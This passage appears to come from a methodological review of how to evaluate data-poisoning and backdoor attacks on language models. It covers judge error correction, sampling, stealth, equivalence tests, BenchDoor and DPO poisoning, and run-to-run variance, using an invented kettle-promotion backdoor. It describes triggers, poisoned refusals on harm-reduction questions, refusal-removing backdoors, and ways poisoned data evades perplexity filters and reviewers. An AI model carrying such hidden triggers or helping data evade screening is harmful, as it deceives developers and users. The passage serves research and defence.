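| BackdoorUnalign: no refusal phrase, without trigger | 78% | 10% | 0% |

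The Biden result is the strangest. Yan and colleagues' attack made 44.5% of answers negative, but when Li and colleagues repeated it, none were negative and about 70% were positive. Li and colleagues suggest two explanations. They wrote the poisoned examples with GPT-5.1 instead of the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, so the examples may have been less negative than intended. They also judged the answers with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4, and the two models may have different thresholds for positive and negative.

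The poisoned examples seem the more likely cause. A different judge might label many negative answers neutral, but it would have to differ drastically from the first to label none of the 200 answers negative and most of them positive. The evaluator could check by reading 50 of the poisoned examples and having both judges score the same saved outputs. A clean control would also help, because the models may already have been fairly positive about Biden. Answers on comparable topics were positive at most 0.5% of the time, which suggests that the training did change something, but those questions were about other subjects.

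Li and colleagues nevertheless count the positive answers as successful steering when they compare the attacks. If the payload is negativity about Biden, the attack success rate is 0%. An evaluator who redefines the payload after seeing the outputs can count almost any change as a success.

The code version doesn't need a judge, since string matching can find the inserted line. Its success rate was well above the original 39.6%, so something other than scoring must differ between the two experiments, possibly the models, the training set-up or the poisoned examples.

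BackdoorUnalign shows that scoring by refusal phrases can be misleading. The smallest model "complied" with 84% of triggered requests, but also with 78% of untriggered ones, a difference of three prompts out of 50. It had no safety training to undo, so Li and colleagues leave it out of their comparison of attacks. They then trained each poisoned model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. On the 3-billion-parameter base model, apparent compliance rose to 100% both with and without the trigger. They conclude that its ability to refuse had collapsed. That may be right, but it would be odd for training on refusals to make a model comply with everything, and a model that had begun to produce nonsense would get the same score because its output would contain no refusal phrases. A rubric judge, or a person reading the responses for half an hour, could tell whether the model was complying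 or producing nonsense.

In the instruction-tuned versions of the larger models, before the refusal training, the backdoor worked on 82% of triggered requests for Llama and 56% for Qwen, and on no untriggered ones. After the training, it worked on 88% of triggered requests for Llama and 6% for Qwen. With 50 test prompts, the Llama increase is only three prompts and could easily be chance, while the Qwen decrease is 25 prompts.

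### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator can measure a judge's errors by labelling some outputs by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's. The evaluator needs both the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of outputs with the payload that it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of outputs without the payload that it flags.

Suppose the Brindlecote payload is now a hint that other makers' kettles are unsafe. The evaluator hand-labels a random sample of the answers, and the judge turns out to have flagged 90% of those with the hint and 5% of those without. If the true rate is θ, the rate the judge reports will be

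observed rate = sensitivity × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ).

The first term is the payloads it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with the two error rates estimated from a hand-labelled calibration set. The judge must be better than guessing, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a sensitivity above the false positive rate.

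On triggered questions, the judge flags 60% of the poisoned model's answers and 8% of the clean control's.

| Model | Judge's rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 60% | (0.60 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 64.7% |
| Clean control | 8% | (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 3.5% |
| Difference | 52 points | 61.2 points |

The correction raises the poisoned model's rate and lowers the control's. The judge's main error is missing the payload when it is common, but most of the answers it flags may be false alarms when the payload is rare. In this example, about 97% of the flagged answers from the poisoned model contain the hint, compared with 40% of those from the control.

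*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the payloads the judge missed, so it would give the poisoned model an ASR of 58.2%. Precision also depends on how common the payload is, so a figure measured on one model will be wrong for another even if the judge has the same error rates on both. The correction did change the paper's conclusions, since the jailbreak that looked strongest on one small model before correction was the weakest after it.

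The outputs for hand-labelling should be a random sample. If the evaluator labels equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers to save time, she must weight them by their real proportions before calculating sensitivity, or the missed payloads will count for too much or too little. The confidence interval for the attack success rate should also include the uncertainty in these estimates.

The corrected rate is negative when the observed rate is below the judge's false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether items from peer reviews were similar, measured a false positive rate of 3 in 94 and set negative corrected rates to zero. This is sensible for a reported percentage, but a corrected rate well below zero suggests that the judge has a lower false positive rate on the outputs being scored than on the calibration set.

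### When the errors differ between groups

The Brindlecote calculation uses the same error rates for both models. That assumption can easily fail, because poisoning may change an answer's tone, length or fluency as well as its content, and judges respond to all of these. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, while trying to keep the information the same, lowered the average ratings by 0.44 to 1.95 points.

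Suppose the poisoned model writes more excitedly about kettles in general, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of its innocent answers instead of 5%. The true rate is then (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 57.1%, so the correction in the table moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in comparisons of two models' accuracy on exam questions. Its main diagnostic is the denominator, sensitivity minus false positive rate, which is 0.85 for the Brindlecote judge. It was much lower for real judges. On biology questions, the better of two judges scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using one model's error rates for both reversed the result, giving a confident lead to the less accurate model. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so correcting with a poor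 judge can give a worse estimate than not correcting at all.

The remedy is to hand-label outputs from the poisoned model and the control separately. Fiedler recommends comparing the two sets of error rates before pooling them, and warns that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. For the control, most of the effort should go into estimating the judge's false positive rate. Only about seven of the control's 200 answers contain the hint, too few to estimate sensitivity well, but errors in sensitivity have little effect on the corrected rate. A sensitivity of 70% instead of 90% would raise it only from 3.5% to 4.6%, whereas a false positive rate of 8% instead of 5% would reduce it to zero.

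Blinding removes one source of unequal errors. The evaluator shuffles the outputs and hides which model wrote each one and whether the trigger was present, so that a judge who expects the poisoned model to misbehave can't read its answers less charitably. Model judges also need blinding, because an odd phrase in the question may affect their scores. StrongREJECT gives its judge the original request rather than the jailbroken version, and a poisoning evaluator can likewise show the judge the question without the trigger. An answer may still reveal the condition, for example by addressing the customer as a neighbour. Blinding also can't correct a judge's dislike of the poisoned model's style. Nguyen and colleagues advise recording whether human reviewers knew which attack or model they were looking at.

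It is also better to judge the attack with a different model from the one that wrote the poison. In the repeat of Virtual Prompt Injection, GPT-5.1 wrote the poison and scored the result, so any quirk in how it classifies text as negative would have affected both.

### Temperature and repeated samples

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token and normally gives the same answer to the same question. Higher temperatures make less likely tokens more common. A payload that appears in 30% of answers at normal settings might never appear at temperature 0, while one that appears in 70% might appear every time. Evaluators should test at the temperature the developer will use, and can add a run at 0 for comparison.

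When sampling is random, one answer per question is a noisy measurement, so it makes sense to collect several. The evaluator then has to choose what to count. The share of all answers that contain the payload estimates what a typical user would see. The share of questions with at least one such answer estimates what a persistent attacker could get, and it grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

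1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% in one attempt, about 60% in 90 and about 98% in 400. Hu and colleagues measured success this way, giving their agent 32 attempts per task. If every task had been equally vulnerable, their 20% success rate would correspond to about 0.7% per attempt.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge's errors were independent and its false positive rate were 1%, it would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers for 39.5% of questions. The Brindlecote judge, with a rate of 5%, would do so for 40% of questions after only ten answers. The error correction above applies to individual answers, so the evaluator should use it for the per-answer rate and validate the judge separately for any count based on the best of several attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends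 collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on Llama 2 without a jailbreak. When they asked each of the 50 harmful requests once, the model had no successes under any of the three scoring methods. They then asked each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. This time, 100% of requests had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, 80% had one that passed the classifier, and 50% had one that passed the rubric judge. One author read the answers informally and judged that about 42% of requests had a successful one. An evaluator who gave a poisoned model 100 attempts per request and its clean control only one could report a large attack effect where none existed.

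### Graded and yes-or-no scores

A yes-or-no score suits payloads that are either present or absent, such as a link to a shop. Praise comes in degrees. A poisoned model might describe Brindlecote slightly more favourably in every answer without any answer being favourable enough to score a yes, and a graded score can detect that shift.

Averages of graded scores can be ambiguous, though. Ten answers that all score 0.5 have the same average as five that score 1 and five that score 0. If success means a score above 0.5, the first set has an ASR of 0% and the second 50%. The evaluator should set the threshold before looking at the results and report the distribution of scores as well as the average.

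A graded scale may also contain less information than it seems to. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the average rubric score was within six points of the yes-or-no rate for every combination of model and jailbreak. Their judge evidently scored most answers close to 0 or 1.

The arithmetic needs checking as well. An earlier write-up of the same experiment gave the StrongREJECT formula without the step that rescales the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1. Taken literally, it gives every non-refusal a score of at least 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rubric would only count non-refusals. The published averages all lie between 0 and 1, so the code probably did rescale the ratings, but the researchers say this still needs to be verified.

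## Measuring side effects and stealth

An attack with a high success rate achieves little if the developer notices something odd and discards the data or the model. Papers therefore also report how hard an attack is to detect, which they usually call stealth. An attack can be hard to detect in several ways, and evidence of one is only weak evidence of the others.

### Four meanings of stealth

Fendley and colleagues distinguish the properties that researchers have called stealth and give a formula for each. Four of them matter most when judging post-training data.

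| Property | Term in the review | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model does ordinary work as well as before | Clean performance | Average score on clean test inputs |
| The attack needs few poisoned examples | Efficiency | Attack success and clean performance at each poison rate |
| The poisoned data looks normal | Input stealthiness | Average naturalness of the poisoned inputs |
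| The finished model passes inspection | Model stealthiness | A detector's score, higher when the model looks clean |

An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Twenty-five examples containing "cf" are a small amount of poison and might not affect ordinary performance, but anyone who read them would see the string. Phantom Transfer, which Draganov and colleagues built from short, innocent-looking answers, survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, but in most of their experiments they poisoned every training example. Audits of the finished models also sometimes detected the attack.

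Improving one property of an attack can make another worse. For example, "clean-label" attacks use only examples whose labels a human reviewer would accept as correct. This makes each poisoned example harder to spot, but the attack may need more of them. Fendley and colleagues cite an attack that reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset with wrong labels, but needed 1.5%, about ten times as many examples, when the labels were correct.

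Two of the review's formulas need changes before anyone uses them on a chat model. The formula for "human label disagreement" adds one whenever the attacker's label matches the human's, so it counts agreements. It would be better to report the share of poisoned examples whose labels reviewers reject. The formula for input stealthiness averages over triggered test inputs and leaves out the responses. Developers who screen data read whole training examples, so they may notice an abnormal response even when the prompt looks normal.

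### Comparing clean performance

An evaluator should compare a poisoned model's clean performance with that of the clean control, as with attack success, because comparing it with the base model can be misleading. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) reports an extreme case in which two models scored only 18.0% and 17.3% at classifying security alerts before fine-tuning. The paper shows that a poisoned model can look like a large improvement on such a baseline while failing completely on the alerts that the attacker chose.

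*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), a paper on image classifiers that predates chat models, compared accuracy after poisoned fine-tuning with accuracy after fine-tuning on the same data without the poison. Souly and colleagues made the same comparison and found similar scores on standard benchmarks with and without the poison.

*PoisonForge* states the same requirement but compares its poisoned models with the original models. The average difference over three general benchmarks was 1.0 percentage point, and the largest was 3.4. If clean fine-tuning would have raised a score by three points and the poison lowered it by three, this comparison would show no change. The benchmarks were also multiple-choice tests, while the attack targeted poems and stories.

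Evaluators therefore need to test clean performance on tasks close to the target as well as on general ones. For Brindlecote, they might use questions about other kettle makers, comparisons of toasters and requests for help with a faulty appliance. A general exam would probably not reveal that a model had become worse at all three.

The evaluator should also measure how often the payload appears where the attacker didn't intend it:

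spillover rate = non-target inputs on which the payload appears ÷ all non-target inputs.

Suppose the poisoned model recommends Brindlecote in 12 of 200 answers about other makers and in none of 2,000 answers about unrelated subjects. The overall spillover rate is only 0.5%, but the rate on questions about other makers is 6%. A report should give the clean control's rates alongside both figures. The 0.47% average in *PoisonForge* likewise depends on which tasks count as non-targets.

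Some spillover is hard to distinguish from success. Draganov and colleagues asked their models for their favourites using 50 differently worded questions, and counted mentions of the target (such as Catholicism) separately from mentions of similar entities (such as Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy). They also asked for least favourites, to check that the models hadn't just learned to say the target's name more often. For Brindlecote, the equivalent check would be to ask which kettles to avoid.

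### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Even with the right control, an evaluator has to decide how large a difference can be and still count as no change. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared poisoned models with models that had the same fine-tuning without poison, using BLEU, which measures how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. Most average differences were below one point, but three scores fell by 2.3 to 2.9 points, all for Qwen models on mathematics data, where the unpoisoned models scored 32 to 35. The paper concludes that poisoning largely preserves usefulness. A reader might reasonably disagree about those three scores, and resolving that disagreement requires a limit on acceptable loss that was set in advance.

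Many papers instead use a significance test, which checks whether the data would be surprising if the two models were equally good. A small test set often can't detect even a substantial loss, so a non-significant result may only mean that the test set had too few questions.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the models differ by enough to matter, and it requires evidence to reject that assumption. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The standard method, two one-sided tests, then checks separately that the poisoned model isn't worse by the margin or more and isn't better by the margin or more. If both tests use a 5% significance level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between minus and plus the margin.

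In an invented example for Brindlecote, the margin is two percentage points. Both models answer the same factual questions about kitchen appliances, first 400 and then 4,000.

| | 400 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control correct | 320 (80%) | 3,200 (80%) |
| Poisoned model correct | 316 (79%) | 3,160 (79%) |
| Only the control correct | 22 | 220 |
| Only the poisoned model correct | 18 | 180 |
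| Difference | −1.0 point | −1.0 point |
| p-value for a difference | 0.53 | 0.046 |
| 90% confidence interval | −3.6 to +1.6 points | −1.8 to −0.2 points |

To calculate the interval, let b be the number of questions that only the control gets right, c the number that only the poisoned model gets right, and n the total. Then

d = (c − b) ÷ n,

standard error = √((b + c) ÷ n − d²) ÷ √n,

and the interval is d ± 1.645 standard errors.

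The 400-question test finds no significant difference, but it can't rule out a loss of 3.6 points, so it doesn't show equivalence. The 4,000-question test finds a significant difference and also shows that the models are equivalent within two points. The poison probably did make the model slightly worse, but by less than the evaluator had decided would matter. (The interval covers only chance in the choice of questions. Training each model again could change the result further.)

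The evaluator can estimate in advance how many questions she needs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for comparing a model with a compressed copy that takes less memory, and it works equally well for a poisoned model and its control:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × r ÷ m²,

where r is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is the margin. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, r was typically 14%, so a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions.

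That number is too low for the 80% chance of success that Singh intends. The 0.842 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal. Each fails 20% of the time and they don't fail together, so both pass only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,000. With the 10% disagreement in the Brindlecote example, the evaluator would need about 2,140 questions if the models were equal, or about 6,200 if the true loss were one point, because only one point of the margin would be left.

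In an equivalence test, the choice of margin matters more than the arithmetic. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark that compares puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points to match the width of its difficulty bands. Four models showed statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points and still counted as equivalent. With that margin, a poisoned model could lose almost ten points and pass as unchanged. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose three points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. For a claim about stealth, the natural margin is the smallest loss that would make the developer investigate, and the evaluator should set it before seeing any results.

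Gains and losses can also cancel out, leaving the total unchanged. Of the 1,707 model comparisons Singh examined, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. An evaluator should therefore report b and c as well as the difference, and read the questions that only the control got right. If most of them are about kettles, the poison has probably had a side effect that doesn't show in the total.

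### When a better score is part of the attack

So far, stealth has meant that the poison leaves the model's ordinary performance unchanged. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, go further by requiring their BenchDoor attacks to raise the model's score on a benchmark while planting a backdoor, so that developers have a reason to use the data.

The experiments covered three tasks. On MMLU, a change in the format of the answer options made the model choose option A. On TweetEval, where the model labels the sentiment of tweets, the backdoor made it label texts about AI as negative. On FalseReject, which tests whether a model answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects, the backdoor made it refuse questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use. The poison rates were 5% for MMLU (1,000 training examples), 10% for TweetEval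 (1,000) and 2% for FalseReject (266).

They also tested five scenarios for how the poison reached the model. In the first, the attacker supplied only training data. In the next three, the attacker controlled the benchmark's test set, which some developers train on. The developer used the test set directly, used a version rewritten by a language model, or used the rewritten version after removing examples too similar to the originals. In the fifth, the attacker controlled both training and test data and put a shared cue in both to help the model score well. Running three tasks in each scenario on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, gave 30 configurations. The gains below are in percentage points.

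| Task and route | Qwen gain | Qwen ASR | Gemma gain | Gemma ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: training data | 2.3 | 95.8% | 3.6 | 100% |
| MMLU: test set | 40.3 | 89.4% | 46.0 | 99.8% |
| MMLU: rewritten test set | 35.4 | 99.4% | 39.5 | 99.6% |
| MMLU: rewritten and filtered | 34.8 | 99.4% | 39.5 | 99.0% |
| MMLU: training data with shared cue | 36.4 | 99.2% | 43.8 | 100% |
| TweetEval: training data | 17.4 | 99.7% | 20.6 | 100% |
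| TweetEval: test set | 49.5 | 100% | 53.2 | 100% |
| TweetEval: rewritten test set | 32.6 | 100% | 42.8 | 100% |
| TweetEval: rewritten and filtered | 30.0 | 100% | 42.1 | 100% |
| TweetEval: training data with shared cue | 41.9 | 100% | 46.8 | 100% |
| FalseReject: training data | 37.3 | 91.7% | 36.4 | 99.7% |
| FalseReject: test set | 22.1 | 87.3% | 19.4 | 99.7% |
| FalseReject: rewritten test set | 20.2 | 94.3% | 19.2 | 100% |
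| FalseReject: rewritten and filtered | 20.5 | 90.3% | 17.5 | 100% |
| FalseReject: training data with shared cue | 29.9 | 82.3% | 14.8 | 96.7% |

Every configuration raised the benchmark score, and attack success ranged from 82.33% to 100%. The rows for training data alone are the most worrying because the benchmark there was untouched. A developer who adopted the data after seeing TweetEval accuracy rise from 56% to 74% would have been following ordinary good practice.

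The poison didn't cause these gains. For MMLU and TweetEval, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with the same model before any fine-tuning, so the gain includes everything it learned from the clean examples. For FalseReject, they compared it with a model trained on the same total number of examples, all of them general instructions. That model saw none of the 1,034 clean examples on sensitive subjects that helped the poisoned model. In the scenario with poisoned training data, the gain shrank on all three tasks as the poison rate rose, so a model trained on a clean version of the same data would probably have scored higher still. Comparing with the developer's existing model is the right way to test whether the data would tempt her, but measuring how much the poison reduced performance requires a clean control.

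The larger gains need even more caution. Training on the test set raised accuracy on MMLU and TweetEval to about 99% or 100%, which would be expected with or without a backdoor. The poisoned test sets also contained the attacker's labels, so the payload was scored as a correct answer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 56.5% on the clean TweetEval benchmark and 50.5% on the poisoned one, about the drop expected if nearly all its answers on the poisoned 10% were marked wrong. Learning the backdoor could then raise the poisoned score by up to ten points.

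The untouched FalseReject benchmark contained no questions on the two target subjects, so it couldn't show that the model had started refusing such questions. This is a reason to test tasks close to the target, although a developer who doesn't know the target has to cover many subjects.

Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the main results give attack success only after training, with no rate for a clean control. They also chose the poison rates after seeing how Qwen responded to different ones, so the table shows the attacks at rates already known to work. On TweetEval, 100 poisoned training examples gave at least 99% success when the attacker supplied training data or controlled both datasets. Attacks through the test set alone succeeded less than 8% of the time, even at twice that poison rate. Rewriting removed rare-token triggers every time, but a topic trigger survived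 in at least 99.58% of examples.

All 30 configurations used supervised fine-tuning, and the attack did much worse with DPO. For the DPO test, Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs from HH-RLHF so that the preferred answer was negative about AI, and started from two models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on clean data. The last row gives the share of poisoned training pairs on which the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer.

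| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before and after DPO | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
| Helpfulness score before and after DPO | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |
| Poisoned pairs preferred before and after DPO | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |

Pythia and Qwen both learned the attacker's preference on nearly every training pair but rarely acted on it when given new prompts. Testing only on the training pairs would have made the attack look almost perfect. Pythia's one-point gain in helpfulness could easily be chance. Qwen's helpfulness gain would make the data very attractive, but the backdoor hardly worked.

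In *Thought-Transfer*, as in BenchDoor, poison comes with better scores. Models trained on the poisoned reasoning data consistently beat the base model on benchmarks, even at high poison rates. A developer offered data that improves benchmark scores should at least test a model trained on it on a benchmark from a different source, and compare it with a model trained on clean data for the same task.

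### Does the poisoned data look normal?

Perplexity is the easiest test of naturalness to run. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the inputs in poisoned examples and an equal number of clean ones, and treated high perplexity as suspicious. They summarised the result with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

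| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 |

With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, this test caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU examples and none of the poisoned examples from the other datasets. But an AUROC near zero means that the poisoned examples are easy to tell apart because they are unusually fluent, not that they blend in. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would give an AUROC of about 0.9 on TweetEval and FalseReject. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the test may help. A fair test of naturalness should look for differences in both directions.

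The choice of clean examples also matters. On TweetEval, the poisoned texts were generated and the clean ones were real tweets, which probably explains much of the gap. Draganov and colleagues controlled for this by generating a clean dataset with the same model and the same request for short answers, leaving out only the instruction to love the target. A reviewer who can tell the poisoned dataset from this control has detected the poison rather than a difference in style.

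Results from human and model reviewers depend heavily on what the reviewers are told. If the evaluator asks people only to rate how natural each text sounds, she measures fluency. If she tells them to look for "speaking as a neighbour", they will find every example, but she won't learn whether a developer who doesn't know the phrase would notice it. Draganov and colleagues tested model reviewers under two conditions. In the basic one, the reviewer was told to look for poisoning but not told the method or the target. In the other, it was given a full description of the attack, including the target and examples. Reporting the results from both conditions gives a range that probably includes what a real developer could detect.

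Their result with the fully informed reviewer is less impressive than it sounds, because they had used the same reviewer, GPT-5.1-mini, to screen the data while building the attack, discarding every example in which it detected any liking for the target. A determined attacker could do the same, but the evaluator should also test with a reviewer that wasn't used to make the poison. Their classifier provides better evidence of stealth. They trained it on labelled examples of the clean data and four kinds of poison, and it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

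A reviewer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the data from five attacks, while Claude Opus 4.7, given an auditing prompt, flagged three of the five every time.

For Brindlecote, a fair review would mix poisoned answers with other contractors' clean answers about kettles, and hide which are which. The evaluator would tell reviewers what the data is for, that some of it may be poisoned, and how many false alarms the developer would tolerate. She would also let them see many examples together, because "speaking as a neighbour" is unremarkable from one customer, but a reviewer who saw it 25 times would wonder about it.

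### Does the finished model pass inspection?

A model's stealth depends on what the audit looks for. Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly, had another model interrogate them, and gave them sentences to finish, such as "My loyalty is to". *Localize-and-Detect* instead searches a model's outputs for strings that recur but are absent from the base model's answers. This search might catch a brand name but would probably miss a change of tone.

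A trigger makes these audits harder, and Draganov and colleagues found that their audits did worse on backdoored models. An auditor who never writes the trigger, "speaking as a neighbour", will see the model praise Brindlecote in 32% of its answers. She should put the same questions to the clean control model, which praises Brindlecote in 30% of its answers, before deciding whether the 32% is suspicious.

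## Repeating runs and reporting uncertainty

The Brindlecote attack success rate of 85% comes from a single poisoned model. If the developer trained that model again on the same data, with only the random choices changed, the rate might be 90% or 15%. An evaluator who trains once can't tell whether her result is typical.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What changes | Needs a new training run? |
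|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Random starting values of newly added weights | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the poison arrives | Yes |
| Poison selection | Which examples carry the poison | Yes |
| Test prompts | Which questions the evaluator asks | No |
| Output sampling | Which answer the model happens to generate | No |
| Judge | How the judge scores a borderline answer | No |

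A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. In fine-tuning, most weights start from their pretrained values, so random initialisation affects only new parts, such as the matrices that LoRA adds.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much these choices matter for a poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter language model that flags prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. The poisoned examples were injections that opened with a citation of a technical standard and were labelled "benign". In a first pass with one run at each poison count, attack success was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which suggested a sharp threshold. Lelle then trained three models at every count from 15 to 24. Some of the results are below.

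| Poison count | Mean ASR | Standard deviation of ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

Across repeated runs, attack success rose gradually with the number of poisoned examples rather than jumping suddenly, and it varied widely between runs with the same number. Mean success fell by ten points between 21 and 22 poisoned examples, almost certainly by chance. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of less than two points at every count, so someone who repeated only the clean tests would have concluded that the runs were nearly identical.

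All the models were tested on the same 60 triggered prompts and always gave their most likely answer, so neither the choice of prompts nor random sampling can explain the scatter. Lelle attributes it to differences in which examples were poisoned. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this effect from those of the starting weights and the data order, because a single seed set all three.

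The published standard deviations are also too small. They fit the formula that divides by the number of runs, but the usual formula for a sample divides by one less. With three runs, the correction raises the largest value from 21.7 points to 26.6. Even then, three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the rates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anything from about half the estimate to six times it. The low standard deviation at 19 examples, in the middle of what Lelle calls the high-variance transition, is probably due to chance.

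An evaluator can isolate one source of variation by changing it and holding the others fixed. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* comes close to this. It used three seeds to draw different poisoned examples from a pool of 5,200, and kept the rest of the pool in the training set with the original answers. The seed therefore changed which prompts were poisoned while the number of training examples stayed the same. An evaluator who only wants to estimate an attack's risk can vary everything at once, since an outside attacker doesn't control the developer's seed.

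Earlier work had found similar behaviour in image models. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), the attack succeeded consistently on models with enough capacity, but only sometimes on a small model.

### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Suppose the evaluator trains the poisoned Brindlecote model with five seeds and asks each resulting model the same 200 triggered questions. The attack success rates are 92%, 88%, 15%, 90% and 85%, with a mean of 74%. These numbers are invented, but the four SilentCall runs that differed only in seed varied about as much.

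It is tempting to pool the 1,000 answers and treat them as independent. The standard error is then

√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 1,000) = 1.4 points,

and the 95% confidence interval is 74% plus or minus 2.7 points. This interval covers what might happen if she put other questions to the same five models. It doesn't cover what might happen if she trained a sixth.

That requires using the run as the unit of analysis. The five rates have a standard deviation of 33.1 points, so the standard error of their mean is 33.1 ÷ √5, or 14.8 points. With five runs, the t distribution's multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval extends from 33% to 115%.

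The upper limit of 115% is impossible for a success rate, which is a sign that the mean and standard error summarise these results poorly. The calculation assumes that runs scatter symmetrically around their mean, but four of these runs are close to 89% and the fifth is far below.

In general, if the evaluator trains R models and asks each one P new questions, the variance of the mean success rate is roughly

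σ² ÷ R + p(1 − p) ÷ (R × P),

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and p is the average success rate. Extra questions shrink only the second term. Take a σ of 10 points and a p of 60%. One run with 200 questions has a standard error of 10.6 points. Asking 2,000 questions reduces it to 10.1, while training five models and asking each of them 200 reduces it to 4.7. Collecting a hundred answers to every question has the same limitation as asking more questions, because it measures one model very precisely and gives no information about the next. (Using the same questions for every run makes the runs easier to compare, but it leaves some error from the choice of questions that extra runs can't remove.)

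### Showing every run

A developer might train the final model once, so an attacker cares about the chance that a single run produces a working backdoor. Four of the five Brindlecote runs did, and a 95% interval for that share is 28% to more than 99%. The mean of 74% doesn't directly measure that chance, and it doesn't describe any of the five models.

With so few runs, the evaluator should report all five rates. The Brindlecote median is 88%, and reporting it alone would hide the failed run. Souly and colleagues plotted each of their five fine-tuning runs and highlighted the median. For pretraining, they showed the range of the three runs for each set-up. *Homeopathic Learning* also plots individual runs, with lines joining the means.

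If the evaluator also needs an interval, she can use a bootstrap, which can include the variation across both runs and questions without assuming a bell curve. She draws five runs at random from her five, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. She draws 200 questions from her 200 in the same way, then computes the mean success rate of the chosen runs on the chosen questions. She repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. Resampling the 1,000 answers directly would treat them as independent and give the misleading 2.7 points again.

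For Brindlecote, this gives an interval of roughly 44% to 91%. It stays below 100% but is probably too narrow. The bootstrap can only reuse the five observed rates, and about a third of the resamples leave out the failed run. If the true failure rate is one run in five, an evaluator who trains five models has the same one-in-three chance of seeing no failures. Her bootstrap interval would then be narrow and close to 90%, because resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data.

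### Repeating a defence

Defences add their own randomness. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested a selection of the defences. They repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using an attack that stamps a small pattern onto 0.5% of the training images. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely under more than half of those tested.

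A single run can therefore make such a defence look excellent or useless. The experiment used one image dataset and one small image classifier, so the proportion may well differ for language models. However, Lelle also found stable clean accuracy alongside unstable attack success in a language model, so a stable clean score is not evidence that a defence is stable.

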